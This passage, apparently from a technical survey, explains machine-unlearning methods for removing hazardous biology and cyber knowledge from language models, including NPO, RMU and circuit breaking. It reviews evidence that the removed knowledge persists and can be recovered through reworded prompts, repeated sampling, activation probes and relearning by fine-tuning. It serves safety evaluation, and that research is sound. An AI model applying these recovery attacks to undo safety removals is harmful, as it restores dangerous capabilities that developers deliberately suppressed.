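L_forget and L_retain are the model's average errors on the forget set and the retain set. For a question x with answer y, the error is −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y. The minus sign before L_forget makes training increase the error on the forget set, which researchers call gradient ascent. α sets how much weight the retain set gets.

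Suppose the forget set includes the question of which receptor the (invented) Kelder virus uses to enter cells. The answer is "LR4", and the model initially gives it a probability of 0.8. The question contributes log 0.8, or −0.22, to the loss. When the probability falls to 0.001, the contribution is −6.9, and at one in a million it is −13.8. The contribution has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the total loss long after the model has stopped giving the answer. If the retain term is too weak to prevent it, the model stops producing coherent text, a failure known as catastrophic collapse.

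The loss lowers the probability of "LR4" but doesn't specify what should replace it, so the model may name another receptor, repeat a word or produce gibberish. The loss also doesn't specify which weights should change. Unless the developer freezes some layers, training adjusts weights throughout the model, in whatever combination lowers the probability fastest. These may be the weights that store the fact or the ones that turn it into an answer. A retain-set question about which gas plants absorb keeps "carbon dioxide" likely, but it protects other biology knowledge only as far as that knowledge depends on the same weights.

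Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a natural stopping point. Preference optimization normally trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps only the rejected answer, which here is the text to forget. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) writes the loss as

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β), where r = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

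π₀ is the original model's probability for the same answer, so r starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. The constant β controls how quickly the pressure eases. Differentiating the loss shows that NPO pushes on each answer with 2r^β / (1 + r^β) times the force of gradient ascent. At the start this factor is 1. Once "LR4" has fallen from 0.8 to 0.001, with β = 1, it is about 1/400. If β is close to zero the factor stays near 1, and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. The loss also can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this limit for NPO's greater stability.

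SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) × average over the forget set of log σ(−(β/|y|) log π(y|x) − γ)

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, |y| is the length of the answer in tokens, and γ shifts the point at which the updates weaken. NPO's updates are equally strong for every answer at first, because r is 1 for all of them. SimNPO's updates are strongest for the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability per token, so they are weaker for material that the model had barely learned.

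### Scrambling activations

RMU, the method from Li and colleagues, ignores the model's answers during training and works on the activations at one chosen layer:

L_forget = average over the forget set of ‖h(x) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over the retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

L = L_forget + α L_retain

Here h(x) is the activation that the model being trained produces at that layer for a token in text x, and h₀(x) is the original model's activation for the same token. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, chosen once at the start, and c sets the target's length. The double bars with a raised 2 mean squared distance. The forget term pushes every activation on dangerous text toward the same arbitrary target, while the retain term keeps activations on other text close to the original model's. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

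In a model with 32 layers where RMU acts at layer 7, layers 1 to 4 process the Kelder virus question exactly as before. The altered layers 5 to 7 replace the activations for the virus's name and the words around it with something close to c·u. Layers 8 to 32 have their original weights, but they now receive an input unlike any in training. The probability of "LR4" falls sharply, and usually no other answer becomes likely. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that this kind of steering lowers the model's confidence in each token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical text. On the question about plants, layer 7 produces nearly the same activation as before, so the later layers give the same answer.

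If the original model retrieved the receptor in layer 12, RMU leaves the weights that did so unchanged. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers.

The target doesn't have to be random. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction u with one associated with truthfulness in two 7-billion-weight models. The models still unlearned the WMDP material and also scored higher on a truthfulness test. Pushing the activations for dangerous text toward a chosen target can therefore change how a model behaves on other tasks. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes another variant, Adaptive RMU, which keeps the random direction but sets the target's length in proportion to that of the original activation.

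Circuit breaking, introduced in 2024, also works on activations but has no fixed target. Its forget loss is

L_forget = average over harmful examples of max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x)))

Training turns the activation until it is orthogonal (at right angles) to its old direction, then stops because the loss has reached its minimum of zero. A retain term like RMU's holds other activations in place. The harmful examples are typically dangerous requests paired with answers, so the method interrupts the model while it is producing a harmful reply. As with RMU, the model often outputs gibberish instead of the answer.

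Gibberish has its own drawback, because it shows a user which subjects the developer tried to remove. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, argue that an edited model should stay fluent on the erased subject. Their method, ELM, trains the model toward a modified version of its own predictions:

P_new(word) ∝ P(word) × (P(word | novice) / P(word | expert))^η

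The original model supplies all of these probabilities, once with an introduction describing a novice in the subject and once with one describing an expert. A word like "the" is about equally likely in both cases, so it keeps its probability. A technical term that is four times as likely with the expert introduction loses three-quarters of its weight when η is 1. ELM also trains the model on fluent text generated this way, so that it writes coherently when the subject comes up. The method works only as well as the original model can imitate a novice.

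### Scores on ordinary tests

Much later work builds on RMU because of its results. Li and colleagues used biology papers and GitHub documents as forget sets and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

Zephyr-7B, a small open chatbot, went from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25%. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Yi-34B, a larger model, went from 75.3% to 30.7% on biology and lost two points on MMLU. Conversation scores also fell only slightly. Three earlier methods did much worse on Zephyr. The one that lowered the biology score most brought it down only to 43.8%, and the resulting model lost seven points on MMLU and could barely hold a conversation.

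Answer-based methods such as NPO can also keep MMLU scores high, but their results vary with the model, the forget set and the amount of training. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts from Zephyr-7B and measured MMLU scores of about 57 to 60% for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, and 61.0% for RMU. SCRUB is an older method that trains the model away from its original predictions on the forget set. But in the experiment with planted facts, SimNPO badly damaged the larger model's general knowledge.

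### What happens to harmless knowledge

An average MMLU score can hide damage to the subjects closest to the forget set. RMU preserved scores on college biology and college computer science but sharply lowered those on virology and computer security. The latter two subjects cover introductory material that a nurse or a network administrator might need.

The choice of retain set is part of the cause. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts to protect these neighboring subjects, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, because training on material close to the forget set tended to teach the model what it was supposed to forget. The developer must choose between protecting harmless virology with a closely related retain set and removing dangerous virology more thoroughly with a distant one. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*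 (2025) also attributes the problem to RMU-style methods themselves, which disturb a whole activation, including the features that harmful text shares with harmless text.

Most benchmarks understate this problem because their forget and retain questions have almost nothing in common. Real questions often involve both kinds of material. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botulinum toxin is a possible bioweapon, so it isn't obvious how a model that has unlearned bioweapons should answer. Their benchmark, BLUR, tests this overlap by combining forget and retain material.

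One test joins a forget question and a harmless question into a single prompt, such as a question about cloning part of a norovirus followed by one about Euler's theorem. The score is the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. A good method scores low on forget questions and high on harmless ones. These are the results for Zephyr-7B after unlearning WMDP material, where "penalty" means an extra term that discourages changes to the model's predictions on the retain set:

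| Method | Forget question | Harmless question alone | Harmless question in a joint prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| NPO with penalty | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

With every method, the model reproduced less than a third as much of its original answer to a harmless question when that question was paired with a dangerous one. In one example, a model trained using gradient ascent with the penalty gave a garbled but recognizable version of Euler's theorem when asked about it alone. When the dangerous question, about norovirus, came first, the answer no longer included the theorem.

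The size of the drop is uncertain. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that overlap in wording is a crude measure, since a correct answer in different words scores badly. They also give no joint-prompt score for the original model, which might score lower when asked two questions at once. Still, the low scores on harmless questions asked alone suggest that all of these methods changed the model's ordinary answers. NPO preserved those answers no better than plain gradient ascent did, despite its more carefully designed loss.

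Another BLUR test replaces one wrong option in an ordinary MMLU question with a term from the forget set. An algebra question might offer "Mpro", the name of a viral protein, as one of its four answers. The right answer stays the same, and a person would find the question easier because the new option is absurd. RMU's score fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while NPO lost less than one point and gradient ascent gained slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that these two answer-based methods had made such terms improbable, which helps the model rule them out. With RMU, a single word from the forget set can disturb the activations that the model needs for algebra, so the method looks more like a filter triggered by vocabulary than the removal of a body of knowledge.

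### Common facts are harder to unlearn

How hard a fact is to unlearn also depends on how often it appeared in pretraining. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, one group of which appeared ten times as often as the rest. They then unlearned questions about people's employers. With gradient ascent on their smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for both the common and the rare biographies. But when the model completed biographies instead of answering questions, it still scored about 20 points higher on the common ones. The difference appeared at every model size they tried, and also with SimNPO.

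The same pattern held for real facts in OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data anyone can search. Facts about capital cities, authors and other subjects were harder to unlearn when their key terms often appeared together in that data. When unlearning caused a similar loss of other abilities, the model forgot rare facts more thoroughly than common ones.

The most dangerous details may be easier to remove than the widely taught biology around them, because they are presumably rarer in public text. A forget set made of research papers contains both. A developer who trains until the common facts are gone will train much more than is needed to remove the rare ones, and the extra training will harm the rest of the model.

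The damage to other knowledge is easy to underestimate. In the biography experiment, accuracy on questions about people outside the forget set fell by 25%, while the ability to complete their biographies fell by only 10%. In OLMo-7B, open-ended question answering sometimes got much worse while scores on a short version of MMLU held steady. Krishnan and colleagues didn't test RMU, but RMU's one-point loss on MMLU was measured with the same kind of multiple-choice test.

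## What new prompts and internal probes still find after unlearning

A low WMDP score after unlearning shows that a model no longer correctly answers the questions when asked in the standard way. Researchers can look for leftover knowledge without changing the weights by rewording the questions or examining the model's activations. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) treats recovery through the prompt alone as a stricter test than retraining, because retraining in effect produces a new model. If a reworded question brings an answer back, the unlearned model still had that knowledge, unless the new wording gave the answer away or the model guessed.

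### Asking the same questions in new words

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested how well unlearning holds up against reworded questions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with about 3 billion weights, on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They then made the model unlearn two of these authors, who account for 40 of the questions. They tried four methods, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO. AltPO lowers the probability of the original answer and raises that of plausible alternatives.

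A standard score called Forget Quality measures how closely the unlearned model's behavior on the forgotten questions resembles that of a reference model that learned only about the other authors. The four methods scored between 0.765 and 0.999, out of a maximum of 1. Two other methods, which work through the prompt without changing the weights, scored 0.006 or less when the forget set grew to 20 authors, so the team left them out of the next test.

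In that test, a second language model reworded each question in eight styles, including role-play, appeals to authority and multiple choice, and tried again when a rewording failed. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it revealed, and scores above 0.2 counted as recoveries.

| Method | Forget Quality | Recovered, direct style | Recovered, multiple choice | Recovered, average of eight styles |
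|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

Before unlearning, the average was 87.5%. *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a Microsoft Research blog post from November 2026, describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

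Some of that gap probably comes from switching measures, because Forget Quality compares patterns of behavior across the whole forget set and doesn't count correct answers. Clever prompting may not explain most of the gap, since the direct style recovered about 80% of the answers by doing little more than asking the original question and requesting a full answer. The team doesn't give a recovery rate for the plain questions, which would separate the two effects.

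The automated judge is another weak point. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the disagreements, the reference answer listed an author's father as a florist and his mother as a game developer. The model's response listed them as an architect and a journalist. The judge scored it 0.739, although both occupations were wrong and the response merely shared 11 of the reference answer's 14 words. Gupta and colleagues report a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and a measure of word overlap, which is less reassuring given this example. The judge also made the opposite mistake, scoring a correct disclosure at 0.190, just under the threshold.

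Some answers are also easy to guess. One fact recovered in the audit was that an author named Basil is male. Testing a model that had never learned about these authors would show how often guessing succeeds. Gupta and colleagues had such a model, the reference for Forget Quality, but they did not test it on the reworded questions.

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes this control, with a larger model, a different judge and 20 forgotten authors. The model that had never learned about those authors still appeared to leak 23.75% of the answers to direct questions, compared with 98.25% for the model that had. The first model had learned 180 similar profiles and could often guess answers that fit the same pattern, such as that an author's books had not become films. Guessing at that rate would explain only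 part of what Gupta and colleagues recovered. The rate in their experiment could be higher, though, because a score of 0.2 is easy to reach and the attack retried failed questions.

Kim and colleagues also found clearer evidence of suppression. They rewrote the questions to describe each author instead of naming them. The original model leaked 15.6% of the answers to these questions, and the never-taught model leaked 3.6%. The RMU model leaked 14.55%, almost as much as the original, but had leaked only 4% when the questions named the author. RMU had apparently blocked the names and left most of the facts in place. NPO reduced the rate to 3.15%, but the model's score on the authors it was meant to retain fell from 0.995 to 0.486.

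In the study that tested the reworded questions, Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them plainly. Only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. This is weak evidence that translating the questions doesn't recover the facts, because the researchers counted a response as a leak only when it shared enough words with the reference answer. A correct answer in Arabic would share almost none with an English reference. Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly with those for the reworded questions.

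Both studies planted their facts by fine-tuning, and a model may store such facts differently from those it learned from many documents during pretraining. Neither set of reworded questions shows how easily someone could recover knowledge of virology.

### Rewording questions about biology

On WMDP's biology questions, rewording has had much less effect. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods with prompts that translated the questions, replaced technical terms, recast them as conversations or added irrelevant text. Seven methods, including RMU, resisted these changes. The exception was ELM, which trains a model to write like a novice. Adding one kind of irrelevant text raised the ELM model's accuracy from about 30% to 57.3%, not far below the original model's 66.5%. Four of the seven resistant methods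 had also lowered general ability, which may explain part of their resistance.

These results are harder to interpret because only 40% of the RMU model's responses were one of the four permitted letters. About 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues gave every other response the 25% expected from guessing, so the overall score was close to chance (0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%). Scores were similar when they instead used whichever of the four letters the model had assigned the highest probability, so the result was not simply due to bad formatting concealing correct choices. The model may have done better on the questions it answered in the right format because they contained fewer of the terms that trigger RMU.

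Multiple choice was also the least effective prompt style in the experiment with invented authors, so a model that withstands it may still answer open questions. Asking an open question only once can also miss knowledge that remains. *Leak@k* (2025) measures whether the forgotten answer appears at least once in k randomly sampled responses. If a model gives the right answer 2% of the time, the chance that it appears in at least one of 64 samples is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* applied this test to a small model that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors using NPO. A single response contained the right answer 18.6% of the time, while at least one of 64 responses contained it 75.9% of the time.

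A high score over 64 samples exaggerates the danger if the attacker can't tell which response is right. Guessing also inflates the score. The RMU model scored 96.7% over 64 samples, higher than the 84.3% of the model without unlearning, so the score must reflect something besides retained knowledge.

### How a probe reads activations

A probe is a small model that learns to predict something, such as the right answer to a question, from another model's activations. The simplest kind is linear. For a yes-or-no question it computes

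p(yes) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation at one layer, σ turns any number into a probability, and w and b are numbers that the researchers fit. They run the frozen model on many questions, save h each time, fit the probe on most of the examples and test it on the rest. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses an 80/20 split, notes that a probe tests whether information is present, not whether the model uses it. If the probe fails, the information may be missing or may just be in a form that a linear probe can't read.

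A successful probe can mislead too, because it may have learned the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking this with a made-up task that a probe can solve only by memorizing. A linear probe identified words' parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, but a probe of the same kind reached 71.2% when each word had a random label. They call this 26-point difference the probe's selectivity. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that more complex probes are more likely to pick up signals that the model doesn't use. For unlearning, the natural control is the same probe on a model that never learned the facts.

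Early results varied with the unlearning method. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) probed a version of Llama-2 that had unlearned Harry Potter. On easy two-option questions, the probes found the right answer as accurately as in the original model. After RMU, linear probes found nothing meaningful about the WMDP questions, both in the original WMDP work and in the tests by Jang and colleagues.

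### Hidden-state leakage

*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, from September 2026, argues that linear probes on multiple-choice questions miss much of the knowledge that remains after unlearning. It instead uses probes that write out answers. Each probe starts as a copy of the model's decoder, the final matrix that turns an activation into a score for every possible next token. The researchers attach the copy to an earlier layer, train it on 80% of the questions and answers the model was supposed to forget while keeping the rest of the model frozen, and then test it on the other 20%.

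The paper's theory explains how an activation can carry information that does not affect the output. Suppose the decoder gives two words scores of 2 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 73% and 27%. If moving the activation in some direction adds 3 to both scores, the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the scores. A model could encode a date along that direction without changing its answers. The probes test whether something like this happens.

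In one example, three models that had unlearned a set of BBC news articles were asked for the year of a party, which was 2005. They answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a probe four layers from the end of each model produced 2005. Results were similar on open-ended versions of the WMDP biology questions. Models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO scored almost zero at the output, but probes recovered substantial content from their middle layers. RMU leaked more than NPO and SimNPO in this test, although it had the lowest multiple-choice score of the three.

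These results count against relying on multiple-choice scores, but it is uncertain how much knowledge they reveal. The researchers don't report probing a model that had never learned the material, so some of the recovered answers could be guesses. TOFU also has 20 questions about each author. If questions about the same author were in both the probe's training and test sets, the training examples could have given away some of the test answers.

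Their proposed fix is called Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression, or PARS. It adds a term to the usual unlearning loss:

L = L_forget + α L_retain − β L_probe

L_probe is the average error of the best available probes at several layers. Because of the minus sign, training changes the model so that even these probes do badly on the forget set. The forget term is the NPO loss, so comparing PARS with plain NPO shows what the probes add:

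| Correct answers still recoverable | No unlearning | NPO | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, one response | 26.7% | 18.6% | 13.0% |
| TOFU, 64 samples | 84.3% | 75.9% | 73.7% |
| BBC news, 64 samples | 96.4% | 90.9% | 80.6% |

PARS did better than NPO on all three measures, with little effect on the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. But 64 samples still recovered most of the answers, and brief further fine-tuning on TOFU restored as much knowledge after PARS as after NPO. PARS also added about two hours to training runs that otherwise took one or two. The researchers did not test it on WMDP.

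### Detecting suppressed knowledge without an attack

In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (November 2026), Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues look for suppressed knowledge without the forbidden answers that a generative probe needs for training. They run each question through the model twice, once as written and once with the identifying name replaced, and subtract one activation from the other. The difference should reflect the named subject rather than the wording. They expect these differences to point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, and to scatter if it doesn't.

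To measure scatter, they divide the questions into ten batches, average the differences within each batch and scale each average to length 1. The squared distance between two such directions is

‖d₁ − d₂‖² = 2 − 2 cos(d₁, d₂)

which is 0 when they are identical and 2 when they are at right angles. In ten models from three families, invented TOFU authors always produced more scatter than Harry Potter. The average gap was 1.2, more than half the distance between 0 and 2.

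Knowledge may not be the only cause of such a large gap. The 96 Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five unrelated authors, so their differences might scatter regardless of knowledge. The method may also be detecting familiarity with a name rather than knowledge of facts about the person.

Peleg and colleagues also ran a harder test, of whether scatter predicts recovery after unlearning. They applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then attacked the results in four ways. Across about 45 unlearned models, the reliable correlations were about 0.5 in size, and their direction depended on the attack. More scatter went with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt (−0.51), but with more recovery when the attacker altered the activations directly (+0.48). Putting examples in the prompt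 had almost no effect on average, so there was little recovery to predict. For one of the other attacks, no measure of scatter reliably predicted recovery. When they searched layer by layer, they found stronger correlations for two of the attacks, up to −0.89, but these rest on only 11 and 15 models. A developer therefore couldn't use scatter alone to decide whether a model is safe to release.

Peleg and colleagues say the ideal comparison would be a model trained from scratch without the subject, which they consider too expensive. But in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues had already trained models without dangerous biology text, and these could be a fairly close comparison for weapons knowledge.

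### What a probe can say about the weights

A model computes its activations from its weights and the prompt. If the prompt is fixed and contains nothing about the answer Y, the activations h can't carry more information about Y than the weights do. In the notation of Deeb and Roger's test,

I(h, Y) ≤ I(U(θ), Y)

When a well-controlled probe succeeds, the left side of the inequality is above zero, so the right side must be too, and removal has failed. The probe needs controls because it can learn answers from its own training examples, and the inequality covers only what is in the activations.

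A probe that finds nothing places no limit on how much knowledge remains in the model. RMU, for example, scrambles the activations at an early layer but leaves the later layers' weights alone. A fact stored in those weights may never enter the activations, so a probe would miss it, but an attacker who undid the scrambling could still recover it. Generative probes also get better results on RMU models than other probes do, which shows that a negative finding may last only until someone builds a better probe.

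A successful probe also does not give most attackers a practical way to extract the knowledge. To train one, they would need the model's weights and a supply of correct answers, and anyone who already has most of the answers gains less from the rest.

### Putting removed knowledge back through the prompt

Even after perfect removal, a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt and have the model work with it, because language models can learn from what is in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) make this point in *UnUnlearning* with an example about animals. Suppose a model knows that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer who wants the model never to reason about tigers removes that concept completely, but "big" and "striped" have to stay because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then describe a tiger in those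 terms, and the model can reason about it again.

The argument also applies to a model that never saw the word "tiger", so no improvement in unlearning would solve the problem. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent dangerous uses also need to filter what goes into and comes out of the model. They limit the claim to preventing dangerous uses. Someone who wants a company to delete their personal data loses nothing when a user types the same data back in. The paper makes a conceptual argument and includes no experiments.

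How much this weakens the case for removal depends on what the user has to supply. Removing a concept achieves very little if the model can work out the dangerous part from a short, ordinary description. This is most likely when the developer has deleted a name or definition but kept the science behind it. But a user who has to type in a complete laboratory procedure already had the procedure. The model might still help by explaining a step or finding a mistake, but removal has achieved its aim of stopping the model from being the source.

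The difficult cases lie in between, where a user can get a document but can't understand it without help. A novice could paste in a technical paper, or have a search tool fetch it, and ask the model to explain it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. Removal protects against this kind of user only to the extent that the document is hard to find, so it may help considerably with rare details and hardly at all with anything in a textbook.

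Some current unlearning methods interfere with a model's use of knowledge supplied in the prompt. In an example from *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025), the prompt gave an invented author's home city as Karachi and asked how it had shaped her writing. A model unlearned with NPO wrote about Tokyo, and one unlearned with RMU produced gibberish. This interference might slow an attacker, but it would also frustrate a doctor who wants help with a virology paper. The paper's method trains the model to use such facts again when they appear in the prompt, which would help both the doctor and the attacker.

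## How later fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

Prompts and probes don't change an unlearned model's weights, but anyone who can fine-tune the model can train it to answer again. This is a flawed test of removal, because fine-tuning can also teach the model material it doesn't know. *BLADE* (2026), for example, reports that its unlearning method weakens after one round of fine-tuning on the forget set, but a model that had never seen the material would also improve after such training.

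### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that separates recovering old knowledge from learning it anew:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent of one another, so that learning some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. One of their sets pairs major events of the 20th century with the years they happened.
2. Split the facts at random into two groups, T and V. They used five batches of 157 questions, with four batches in T and one in V.
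3. Run the unlearning method on T and V together.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, with the correct answers.
5. Test the model on V, which the retraining never included.

If unlearning removed the facts, retraining on T can't restore accuracy on V, because T contains almost no information about V. If accuracy on V does come back, the weights still contained the information, so the mutual information in Deeb and Roger's definition of removal was above zero.

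They ran this on Llama-3-8B with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. Each method ran at a strength that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. They then computed a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

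Retraining the original model as well makes the comparison fair, because practice with the question format could raise its score too. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method on the event years, the MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions.

To see what such a rate means, suppose the original model scores 80% on V after retraining and the unlearned model scores 70.4%. The recovery rate is 70.4 / 80, or 0.88. These are multiple-choice questions with four options, though, so a model that knew nothing would still score 25%, for a recovery rate of 0.31. Subtracting chance from both scores gives a better estimate of how much knowledge came back:

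(70.4 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 45.4 / 55 ≈ 0.83

On this corrected scale, a model with none of the relevant knowledge scores 0. The correction has little effect when recovery is high but a large effect when it is low.

Recovery was low for two methods in one of Deeb and Roger's experiments. They invented people with random birth years, fine-tuned the model on those facts, and then tried to remove them. The recovery rate was under 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it was still high for RMU. If the original model scored close to 100% on these questions, a model that knew nothing would have a rate of about 25%, so the first two methods seem to have removed most of the facts. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the birth years. It never scored above 31.2% on V, which confirms that training on T reveals little about the answers in V.

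This is only one dataset, but it suggests a method that removes planted facts, like those in TOFU, may do much worse on weapons knowledge learned in pretraining.

The need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain the failure. When Deeb and Roger dropped the retain loss, retraining often still recovered the facts. With RMU on the event years, they strengthened the unlearning until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and the model still did well on V after retraining.

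Low accuracy on V is weaker evidence than high accuracy, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on T would undo the hiding for T but leave V hidden. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case. They taught a model the invented birth years while allowing only the first half of its layers to change. They then trained it to unlearn some of the birth years and retain others while allowing only the second half to change, so the facts were still in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. The test detected this kind of hiding, though a method designed to defeat the test might hide facts better.

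### Relearning from harmless data

An attacker doesn't need any of the forbidden facts to bring the knowledge back by fine-tuning. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on general background paragraphs generated from public articles related to 15 WMDP questions. They checked that the paragraphs did not directly answer any of the test questions. A judge model scored open-ended answers to 70 WMDP questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning and 1.0 after unlearning with NPO. Fine-tuning on the background paragraphs raised its average to 5.08.

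Some of that rise may be recovered fluency, because the judge gives relevant answers higher scores and an unlearned model often produces gibberish. A smaller experiment by Hu, Fu and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a model to memorize lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", and then made it unlearn the lists. Next they retrained it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony", so it never saw "Mark" during retraining. When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the model produced it in every test after 17 training steps. It produced the pair in 23% of tests when the pair had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once.

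Unlearning had made both names improbable but had not broken the link between them, so restoring one restored the other. Retraining on fragments ending in "Anthony" brought back the pair in 100% of tests, compared with 20% for lists of women's names and 9% for gibberish. This suggests that ordinary virology text, which is easy to find, would restore weapons knowledge better than random text.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) found an even stronger effect in image classifiers. After unlearning, the classifiers recognized about 50% of the images in the forget set. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised this to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without the forget set stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the retained images had not taught it to recognize those in the forget set.

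The effect also occurs in language models, though less completely. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, made a model with about 1 billion weights unlearn some of the invented TOFU authors and then fine-tuned it. They measured extraction strength, which is high when the model can complete an answer from a short opening piece of it:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After retain data | After retain and forget data |
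|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the authors | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

Fine-tuning barely changed the control model in the first row, which had never learned about these authors, so fine-tuning must have recovered old knowledge in the other models. RMU had looked better than NPO before the attack but was by far the worst afterward.

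Fine-tuning on harmless data can also partly undo unlearning. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that ordinary instruction-following examples bring back some of the forgotten material, even though they contain none of it. A company that downloads an unlearned model and fine-tunes it for customer service could restore some hazardous knowledge without meaning to.

### Why recovery is cheap

A model needs a lot of text to learn virology in pretraining, but Deeb and Roger's retraining used only 628 questions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps. This is probably because fine-tuning only has to reverse whatever the unlearning method did to hide the knowledge, rather than rebuild it.

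A simplified model shows why this takes so little data. Suppose the probability of a correct answer to question i is

p(i) = σ(aᵢ − b)

where σ turns any number into a probability. The strength of the stored fact is aᵢ, and b is a suppressor that all the facts share. At first every aᵢ is 4 and b is 0, so each answer has a probability of 98%. A method that wants to lower the probability of 785 answers could reduce each aᵢ or raise b. Every question pushes b in the same direction, while only one question pushes each aᵢ. Training therefore raises b about 785 times as fast as it lowers any single fact. Once b reaches 6, each probability is down to 12%, and the stored facts have hardly changed.

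An attacker who retrains the model on 628 of the questions benefits from the same shortcut that made unlearning easy, but in reverse. Retraining brings b back down long before it changes any aᵢ by much, so the other 157 answers return along with the 628 in the training set.

Real models have no single number like b, and researchers describe the shared change in different ways. Deeb and Roger cite work by Jain and colleagues, which found that the changes made by fine-tuning are relatively superficial and easy to reverse. On this account, unlearning puts a thin wrapper around capabilities that remain intact. This would also explain why facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove, since they are part of the wrapper and another round of fine-tuning can reach them.

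Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, propose something more specific: unlearning creates an inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses certain answers in certain contexts. One inhibitor covers the whole forget set, so removing it for some facts removes it for all of them. They tested this by trying to create several inhibitors. For a forget set with two parts, A and B, layered unlearning works in two stages:

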